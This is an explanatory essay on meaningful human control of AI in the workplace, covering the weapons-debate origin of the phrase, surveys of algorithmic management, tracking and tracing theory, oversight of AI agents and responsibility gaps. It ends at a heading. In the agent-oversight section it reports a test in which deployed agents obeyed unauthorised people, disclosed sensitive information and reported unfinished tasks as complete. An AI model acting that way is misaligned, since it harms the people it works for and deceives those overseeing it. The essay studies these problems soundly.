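# Meaningful human control of AI at work, and design for freedom, justice and responsibility

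## What is meaningful human control, and why did it reach the workplace?

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they can guide it by moral reasons and can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Campaigners brought the phrase into international debate in 2013, when arguing about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars, surgical robots and recruitment software, and now to ordinary jobs, where some people operate AI systems and others follow the systems' instructions.

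Calls for meaningful human control come from a worry about what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Placing a person somewhere in the process does not close the gap by itself, and most of the debate is about what else that person needs.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

In March 2013 a junior British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the law of weapons, compared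 the two statements. It pointed out that nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters of its mission. If setting those parameters counts as human control, the minister's promise rules out nothing. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" so that the promise would exclude some weapons.

The organisation gave a non-exhaustive list of three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 also had a deeper objection to the ministry's view that judging whether civilian harm is excessive is a hard problem for software. The laws of war forbid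 civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula determines when harm is excessive. Article 36 held that deciding this is a moral judgement, which the law requires from people who are free to comply or not.

In November 2013, Article 36 gave diplomats in Geneva an example that has lasted. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, since the weapon does not fire until they press the button. But they don't know what the weapon will hit, or why, so they have no grounds for refusing, and a simple relay could replace them without changing any outcome. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) based the requirement for meaningful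 human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and the second is that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, is not control in any substantive sense.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, contrast the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the steering of the missile to another computer. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is still in control because, unlike the button-presser, the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the general situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. A person can therefore rely on machines and decide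 quickly but still be in control, provided there is time for an informed decision. The two also say that someone must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its users, so that the control is effective, and no operator can do all of this alone.

People can exercise some control over a machine before it starts. Article 36 (2014) describes sensor-fused weapons, which a commander fires over a chosen area and which then strike the first object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of an engine. That object might be a tractor or a school bus. The commander cannot choose the target after launch, so any control comes from limiting the search area and how long the weapon searches. If both are small, the commander can reasonably know what else is in the area. People can likewise control a scheduling program or a warehouse system by setting limits in advance, as well as by watching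 it run.

Governments took to the phrase quickly. They first met to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* described human control over targeting and attack decisions as the main point of common ground. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the phrase appealed because it left room for some autonomous functions, unlike a ban, because people without technical training could understand it, and because diplomats could use it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means.

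The phrase's looseness caused problems. Article 36 had asked for control over *individual attacks*, because commanders must make legal judgements about each attack. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping those words, so that the phrase could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would become an empty platitude, but they disliked overly strict definitions just as much. Another campaign group had asked for full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off any attack. On their reading, that standard would arguably outlaw weapons as old as the sling.

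UNIDIR's question about what humans are meant to control is, if anything, harder to answer at work. It might be one decision about one employee, the rule that produces thousands of such decisions, or the choice of whether to buy the software.

### From weapons to civilian systems

The example of the light and the button would raise the same problem if the button approved a loan or rejected a job applicant instead of firing a weapon. Abbink and colleagues name three features of AI systems that cause the problem to arise in civilian life too.

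AI can be hard to control because it works quickly. A partly automated car may hand control back too late for the driver to react, and software that sorts or recommends can process far more cases than any person could check. Even the designers of a deep neural network, a system that learns its behaviour from data, may also be unable to explain how it produced a given output. A person who cannot tell where a recommendation came from has poor grounds for overruling it, and investigators later have trouble establishing whose mistake it was. Control is also split among developers, manufacturers, employers, regulators and users, who often have different interests, so it can easily happen that nobody controls the whole system.

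A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved several of these difficulties. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian on a public road when its automated system did not brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. The legal proceedings placed liability on the operator alone. However, the US National Transportation Safety Board named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a key cause, and Abbink and colleagues add that the Arizona regulator arguably bears some responsibility too.

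More human control is not always better, as the same paper makes clear. A self-driving car, unlike a human driver, cannot be drunk. In some tasks a machine is faster and more accurate than the person who would supervise it, so anyone arguing for human control has to show what the person adds to that particular task.

Abbink and colleagues also connect the phrase to a much older fear, that technology shapes society whatever individuals want. They therefore take it to express two ideals. People inside a complex system should keep their own control and moral responsibility, and society should keep some control over how technology develops. An employee with an excellent control panel may have control over their own work but no say in how technology develops.

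### Workers who operate systems and workers whom systems manage

At work the phrase covers two very different positions, and discussions slide easily from one to the other.

The test operator in Tempe was a worker who *operates or supervises* a system, as is a radiologist who checks an AI diagnosis or a recruiter who reviews an automated shortlist. The key question for such workers is whether the job gives them enough information, time, training and authority to realistically intervene.

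A call-centre agent whose calls go through scoring software is *managed* by a system. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, published in Social Europe, reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of the call. Union representatives said these measures could affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some agents had seen their scores fall without explanation, and they could not see the criteria. In some centres agents could ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others a review was hard to get. Agents do not control the software and are not expected to, so the important questions for them are whether anyone does and what they can do about the result.

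Giving the operator more control may not help the agent. Suppose the employer gives the agent's manager a clear display of every score, time to study the scores and the power to change them. The manager now has much more control, but the agent may be just as exposed as before, or more exposed if the manager uses the display to put more pressure on the agent.

One person can also hold both positions. The review essay *Algorithmic Management* cites research in warehouses where an algorithm prompts managers to encourage or discipline workers. A manager who issues a warning at every prompt, knowing nothing else about the case, is in much the same situation as the person with the fire button. Software may well set that manager's targets too.

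### How common is algorithmic management?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed the concept in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft manage workers they don't conventionally employ. *Algorithmic Management* describes a 2020 review in which Katherine Kellogg and colleagues sorted the functions of algorithmic management into direction, evaluation and discipline, and showed that it had spread well beyond platforms. The software need not use AI, and it seldom replaces managers outright. In most documented cases, the system prompts a human manager to intervene. Ride-hailing is a rare example of a system that can run without this intervention.

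The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The survey covered 15 uses, from allocating schedules to tracking location and sanctioning poor performance. According to the summary in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted at least one tool, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

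The OECD itself attributes those totals to its broad definition, which includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it. A single program that records working time is enough to make a firm an adopter. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. American firms used these tools more extensively, with more than three-quarters of managers reporting ten or more of the 15 uses.

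A Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll that the European Commission published in October 2026, produced a much lower figure. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reported that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed already used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and another 21% planned to. Even the 42% overstates the use of algorithmic management, because the question combined it with AI in general. Among the companies using these tools, 47% used them for customer service, the most common use, 36% for performance monitoring, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The poll's definition was itself fairly wide. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), it included tools that only make recommendations and tools with no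 AI. Much of the gap between the poll's figure and the OECD's probably comes from the choice of companies and from the OECD's long list of specific uses, any one of which was enough for a company to be counted.

Mild forms of algorithmic management are already common in Europe, but its most complete form is still unusual. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 70,316 people across all 27 EU states. Because it surveyed workers rather than employers, it shows how many people are affected, not just how many firms use the software. It found that 37% of workers had their hours monitored digitally and 24% had their working time allocated automatically by software. About 2% worked under every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once, and they reported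 more stress and less autonomy. So did a further 7%, many of them in transport, logistics and mining, who were subject to both physical location tracking and automated direction. Other partial combinations showed no significant harm.

According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Eurobarometru*, 90% of companies in a Eurobarometer survey said that people make the decisions, and only 2% reported full automation. The 90% figure doesn't show how much control those people had, because it doesn't distinguish managers who weigh a recommendation from those who just click to accept it. Among managers in the OECD survey who used the tools, 28% saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem in their workplace, the most common complaint, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

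### Responsibility, freedom and justice

*Forward-looking* responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, so the test operator has to watch the road and brake. *Backward-looking* responsibility is having to answer for harm already done, through blame, compensation or punishment. Abbink and colleagues tie both to control, and they take from the law the warning that nobody may declare a person to be in control just for the convenience of having someone to hold accountable. Some independent test has to show that the person has control. An employer can ignore this with a single line in a job description that gives a worker the duty to supervise a system without the means to do it, which leaves the worker to take the blame if something goes wrong.

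Freedom at work means having room to make one's own choices and not being subject to domination, the philosophical term for another's power to interfere with those choices at will. Justice concerns how the benefits and burdens of a technology fall on different people, and what it leaves each of them actually able to do and be. The call-centre agent's case shows why responsibility does not cover freedom or justice. Even if her employer accepted full responsibility for every score, she could still lose pay under a rule she can neither see nor contest.

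The attempt to treat freedom, justice and responsibility together comes mainly from a group of researchers at the Delft and Eindhoven universities of technology in the Netherlands, chiefly the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. In 2018 the two published a philosophical account of meaningful human control based on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking requires that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands it. Van den Hoven had also helped to develop Design for Values, the practice of turning moral values into requirements for a technology during its design. The group's work on labour adds freedom and justice, which are not among the three requirements that Article 36 drew up for weapons.

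## What makes human control of an AI system meaningful?

Philosophers have long asked how much control someone needs over an action to be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from a theory that answers this question. They reasoned that if people act partly through machines, a good answer should also cover what they do through machines.

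### Guidance control

One account of meaningful human control draws on the idea of guidance control, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it, which Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism need not respond to every reason, but it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it, across a fairly wide range of circumstances.

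A man with agoraphobia might see from his window that someone in the street needs help. Going out would be safe and he knows he should go, but the phobia makes it extremely hard to leave the house. He recognises the reason to help but can't act on it, so he has an excuse that a lazy neighbour would not have.

Meaningful control requires ownership as well as responsiveness to reasons, because a brainwashed person may reason flexibly towards goals that somebody else has planted. People make a decision-making mechanism their own when they see that their choices affect the world, see that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose a random method.

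This is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in their brains, upbringing and circumstances. A theory of control over machines needs a view like this. Libertarians about free will believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. No machine has that power, so any decision people hand to a machine would seem to fall outside human responsibility. Sceptics about free will believe that nobody is ever responsible for anything, which leaves no responsibility to preserve. A compatibilist can hold that people remain responsible for some delegated decisions and not others, depending on how the mechanism works.

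Some compatibilist theories set too low a standard for meaningful human control. Hobbes and Hume required only that an action come from a person's own desires and not from outside force. By that standard, a person who presses the fire button whenever a light comes on is in control, provided nobody forces them. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard by requiring that the mechanism behind the action could have responded to a reason for not pressing.

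Fischer and Ravizza had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to include tools, drawing on philosophers of mind who think that people reason partly with things outside the brain. They use "system" to mean a whole arrangement of software, staff, training, rules and physical surroundings. They apply reason-responsiveness to this whole system as the tracking condition, and ownership as the tracing condition.

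### Tracking and tracing

A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour would change when the relevant human moral reasons change. This condition draws on Robert Nozick's 1981 argument that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs happened to have snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. Because it tracks snow rather than the animal, it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

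Tracking requires a system to respond to both facts and reasons. A weapon, for example, must detect whether children are near the target and then act as the relevant people's moral reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect, probabilistic systems, and expect people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They also require that people be able to demonstrate and verify that the system responds to these facts and reasons.

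Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility goes back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. With an automated system, the responsibility may lie with someone else, such as a designer.

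Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's exact limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the knowledge they need, but no individual satisfies tracing. The result is a responsibility gap, a term that covers several kinds of failure.

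Tracing can help prevent harm as well as identify who is to blame afterwards, because a person who understands a system and expects to answer for it has both the means and the motive to prevent harm. Users therefore have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft, and designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

### A warehouse with a fixed target

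Suppose that warehouse software directs pickers, the workers who fetch items from the shelves. Its target is 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and it sends a warning to anyone who falls behind. Walking safely on a wet floor adds 10 seconds per item, and working with a sprained wrist adds 15. These figures are invented.

| Conditions | Seconds per item at a safe pace | Safe rate per hour | Software's target |
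|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, healthy picker | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Wet floor, healthy picker | 40 | 90 | 120 |
| Dry floor, injured picker | 45 | 80 | 120 |
| Wet floor, injured picker | 55 | about 65 | 120 |

Changing one thing at a time shows which reasons the software tracks. When a lorry has to leave early, the software moves that lorry's items to the top of the queue. When a shelf is empty, it stops sending people there. So it tracks the firm's reasons for delivering on time and not wasting wages. But the target stays at 120 when the floor gets wet or the picker has a sprained wrist. On a wet floor, a healthy picker who keeps to a safe pace for an eight-hour shift finishes 240 items short and gets a warning. The software therefore doesn't track the reason to protect pickers from injury.

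Its record might still look good. If the floor is wet on 10 of 250 working days, the target is safe for a healthy picker on the other 240 days, or 96% of the time. But that safety is accidental, as were the classifier's correct answers about huskies.

To satisfy tracking, the target would have to fall to 90 when the floor is wet, return to 120 when it dries, and fall to 80 for the picker with the bad wrist. The firm could install moisture sensors or let pickers report a spill from their handsets. A nurse could enter a lower limit for an injured picker without recording the diagnosis. The software doesn't need data on water or wrists if a supervisor on the floor can see the problem and has the time and authority to change the target, because the supervisor is part of the system too. The firm could also alter the building by closing a wet aisle, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest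 that separate lanes might keep a driverless car under control even if it cannot cope safely with cyclists. The firm can check any of these methods by wetting a patch of floor and watching the target.

Tracing can fail in this warehouse as well. The engineer at the software company knows that the program has no data about floors, but assumes that each site sets safe targets. The site manager knows that she answers for injuries, but she believes that the software adjusts for conditions because the sales brochure called it "adaptive". She needs to learn which data the software uses and which it leaves out, have the power to lower the target, and know that she answers for its effects on pickers. Putting her name in a contract would not meet these needs.

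### Control without a hand on the controls

The site manager may go a whole shift without touching the software, but she could still have control over it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), a study of cars that people can drive either manually or automatically, helps explain how. It places reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. Simple intentions about the immediate act, such as a driver's intention to brake, are at the proximal end. Plans, such as getting home for dinner, are further away, and a society's norms and laws are at the distal end. Distal reasons are usually more complex and more remote in time, and they take effect through more proximal ones.

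Different people typically hold reasons at different points on the scale. In the warehouse, a picker intends to take the next box, the site manager intends to clear tonight's orders, the firm plans to keep its staff healthy over the year, and the state has laws on safety at work. A system that responds to the more distal of these reasons is to that extent under the control of people who are nowhere near it, just as someone who takes a train carries out a plan to get home without steering the train or choosing its speed.

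A system can cause deaths if it responds only to proximal reasons. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and the crash killed the driver. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so in one sense it was under his control. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely, because it neither avoided the lorry nor stopped when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can give people more control if it makes the system respond better to the reasons that matter.

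They show how a designer might apply the scale using two rules. A system should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it should respond to the most proximal reason that passes this test. In one of their stories, a tired driver wants to go past a wrecked car without stopping. The duty to help accident victims is more distal than his wish to get home, so his car disables the steering wheel, pulls over and calls the emergency services. Under these rules, the warehouse system would follow the manager's wish to clear tonight's orders and set the pace at 120 when the floor is dry, but would follow safety law and lower it to 90 when the floor is wet.

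The same rules would let a firm's plans override a picker's wish to slow down. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer these rules only as an illustration, and accept that other designers might prioritize some proximal reasons to leave users more freedom. The scale measures how far a reason is from the act, not how much it should count. They say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

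### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already left this open, requiring only that the reasons be human. A system need not respond to its operator to be under meaningful human control, provided it tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. It may also serve bad ends. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it to gain an advantage. They judge that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, although those reasons are wrong, and the commander knows what the weapon will do. By the same argument, a warehouse owner who knows that the target makes no allowance for wet floors, and wants it that way, has meaningful human control over the software.

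This result is odd for a condition about *moral* reasons, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, traced it to an ambiguity between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and on one influential account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it moves anyone. Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. This distinction is independent of the scale from proximal to distal, since people can be mistaken about the next turning and about their whole careers.

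Writers on meaningful human control had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which count as motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this undermines the theory's foundations. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why a drug addict, for example, lacks control. She has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes it will give her a high, but she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If acting on one's strongest desire amounted to control, she would have it. A theory that draws its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza must therefore define tracking in terms of normative reasons.

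On this reading, tracking fails in the case of the commander's weapon and also in the warehouse, where the danger of a fall is a reason to slow down, whatever the owner wants. That seems the better verdict in both cases, but the reading makes it harder to identify who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hope that identifying whose reasons a system tracks will help to show who controls it, which requires the reasons to belong to particular people. Some reasons do, such as a daughter's reason to visit her mother because it is *her* mother, which philosophers call agent-relative. On classical utilitarianism and many related views, however, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so if a fall would cause suffering, the picker, the manager, the engineer and a passing visitor all equally have a reason to prevent it. A target that drops when floors are wet would then track everybody's reasons,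 so tracking could not identify the person responsible.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out a large family of ethical views. They could return to motivating reasons and look for a new justification. Or they could stop using tracking to identify the responsible person and use only tracing for that, which he prefers. The case of the commander supports this last option. The commander is culpable because he understood the weapon and chose to use it, and he would be no less guilty if everyone agreed that the weapon failed to track good reasons.

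Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that tracking only normative reasons can go too far. Suppose a gambler tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not clear that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for a person's choices is itself a normative reason, though someone would then have to say how much weight that reason has.

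According to Kozlovski, weighing reasons often fails to produce an answer. The example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. A warehouse could face a similar choice between using body sensors to protect pickers' safety and doing without them to protect pickers' privacy. Kozlovski objects that the scale of reasons hides such cases, because it gives each reason a value as if they all shared a unit of measurement. The objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who need only an order and say that the relative position of reasons is what matters. But an order doesn't help when two reasons are equally distant from the act, as two laws or two social norms may well be.

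### Is the theory too vague to use?

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control. Liu and Xu make a similar complaint in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). They call the concept more a philosophy of control than a theory people can act on, and report that it still has no universally accepted definition. Anyone who applies the 2018 conditions has to decide which reasons are relevant, how much responsiveness is enough, and what it takes to understand a system.

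Whether someone satisfies tracing can depend on what counts as understanding the system. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a human-resources executive who uses an accredited program to screen job applicants. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for trusting it, and on its recommendation he rejects an applicant named April. Herbert may well satisfy tracing if understanding the program means knowing what it is for and how it typically behaves. But if he must be able to find out why the program recommended rejecting April, he does not satisfy it, and perhaps nobody does. Kozlovski says the theory is deliberately vague here so that people can adapt it to different settings. An employer could exploit this vagueness by choosing the reading that is easier to satisfy.

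The theory is therefore incomplete as a guide to design. Nobody could derive a target of 90 items an hour from the definition of tracking. But once people have agreed that wet floors matter, they can test the warehouse against that definition and find that it fails. Tracing also rules out the easiest way of appearing to comply, which is to appoint someone who doesn't understand the software. The phrase "meaningful human control" did neither on its own. Researchers have since proposed four properties that designers can aim for, and work to make the theory usable continues, for example in Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Delft dissertation.

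### Agents that choose their own steps

The imaginary warehouse software performs a narrow task, so a manager can test it by wetting the floor. An AI agent is harder to test because it receives a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with little supervision, often by operating other software. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people cannot keep meaningful control of agents just by watching them and stepping in. A person who approves every step saves hardly any work by using the agent, while one who looks only at overall patterns may not see a problem until the harm is done.

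Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a sound proximal reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers teaching them one of her main duties, which is a distal reason the agent missed. She would have objected to the pattern, but it isn't visible in any single refusal.

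Baum and colleagues want her to write down her distal reasons before the agent starts, in a document they call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes and their priority, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Training and technical restrictions make the agent follow the agenda. Afterwards she compares the record of what it did with what she wrote, notices the neglected students, and revises the agenda for the next round. Under this proposal, tracking means that the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes.

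This can work only if the technology lets her write the agenda as reasons that may outweigh one another, not just as a flat list of rules. She must also be able to check the agent's record against the agenda without being overwhelmed by detail, and her revisions must take effect before the next round ends.

Tracing becomes what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. The head of the group owes an explanation for any harm of the kind that her role obliges her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. She is not necessarily to blame, because she may be able to show that the agenda was sound or that she could not reasonably have noticed its flaw. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable.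 Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's earlier reply. The head of the group did have an opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type when she wrote and revised the agenda. If the agent disregarded a sound agenda, the agent's provider must answer for the harm too, but this does not make her any less answerable.

The agenda clearly improves the tracking condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could place a distal reason on a scale, but the agenda puts it in writing, so people can inspect, dispute and correct it. The agenda also helps with Kozlovski's problem, since its author can mark where she is undecided and require the agent to consult her there.

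Baum and colleagues' reply to Veluwenkamp is less convincing. They say that even if everyone has a reason to see students properly taught, this reason enters the agenda through the supervisor's role and so counts as hers. But if her role already makes her responsible, the fact that the agent tracks her reasons adds nothing. They have in effect accepted Veluwenkamp's advice to identify the responsible person by something other than tracking.

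Strict answerability is also weaker in one respect than the original tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required someone who is in a position to understand the system. On the new account, the student is entitled to an answer even when the supervisor cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, so a person can be answerable and still have little to say. Baum and colleagues guard against this by requiring the supervisor to truly write, inspect and revise the agenda. They concede that an organisation could turn all three into paperwork that creates an illusion of control.

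The repair works best for a professional with an AI secretary, and it does not yet cover most workplaces. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who supervises one or more agents, setting aside cases in which several people share the oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or an institution is in charge. They also acknowledge that an employer's policies may dictate part of an agenda, so the person who answers for it did not write all of it. If the warehouse replaced its fixed target with an agent that planned shifts and set the pace, most of these complications would arise at once. The software company would supply the default agenda and head office would supply the purposes. The site manager would add a line about wet floors if head office let her, and the pickers would not write any of the agenda.

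Baum and colleagues do not believe that current agents meet their requirements. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and reported tasks as complete when they were not. They conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet the requirements, its users should wait to deploy it until it can.

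## Who is responsible when AI-enabled work goes wrong?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the harm some machines would cause. He started from the ordinary case, in which a manufacturer tells the operator, usually in a manual, what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If a burning candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

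This rule is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a valuable meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay is not a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a growing number of cases where its usual ways of assigning responsibility do not work.

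Adding a human checker does not easily resolve this. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A pathologist could verify every result and answer for it, but a clinic that had one would not need the program. Employers who buy software to save their experts' time face a milder form of the same problem.

Matthias did not think that someone is to blame for every harm. If a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and the public bears the cost. He also conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. This concession matters more than he allowed, because it shifts attention from what the lift did to the people who decided to sell or install it, and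 they may have known enough to be responsible.

### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that "responsibility" covers several things, any of which can be missing while the others are present. It also argues that the problem predates learning machines. A large bureaucracy can divide a decision among so many people that none of them is to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI involves more people and makes the outcome harder to predict and explain.

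A *culpability gap* arises when someone suffers a wrong but everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose a partly automated delivery van hits a cyclist. The driver relied on the automation, the manufacturer relied on a supplier's software, the supplier trained it on data from other drivers, and a public agency approved the result. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will go without compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

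A *moral accountability gap* can also arise, in which people lose the ability to explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on a neural network for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. Even if the system's designers could explain it, their company may keep the system secret to protect its business. The patient may want an explanation without accusing the doctor of anything. On this view, explaining oneself to others is part of being a reflective person, so a doctor who can't do it loses something too.

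Public officials owe explanations to citizens, courts and parliaments. A *public accountability gap* opens when officials can no longer provide these explanations. In a traditional benefits office, caseworkers met the applicants and had considerable discretion. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Citizens seldom see these people, who may work for a private contractor, and the caseworkers who still meet applicants can explain little to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of systems that some American states used to allocate welfare.

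An *active responsibility gap* exists before anything goes wrong, when people do not see their duty to prevent harm or are in no position to fulfil it. For example, the manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. A soldier may know the laws of war but have had too little training on a new weapon, or be unable to resist pressure from superiors to misuse it. A nurse is in much the same position as the soldier if she knows that she should question an AI's advice but her ward manager penalises every delay.

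No single remedy closes all the gaps, because they have different causes. Engineers can make an AI system more explainable, but an explanation that specialists produce months later is no use to the person who had to act at the time. Lawmakers can set up a scheme that compensates victims without proof of fault, but a rich company could treat the payments as a running cost, and careless work that happened to hurt nobody would go unnoticed.

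Blame does not always require explainability, either. A manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough is culpable for that decision, even if no one can ever explain a resulting crash. This is a good reply to Matthias, because knowing that a machine is unpredictable is itself relevant knowledge. It closes many culpability gaps, provided that the manager knew. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want organisations to make sure in advance that particular people have the knowledge and motivation their roles require, which is the purpose of the tracing condition.

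### The moral crumple zone

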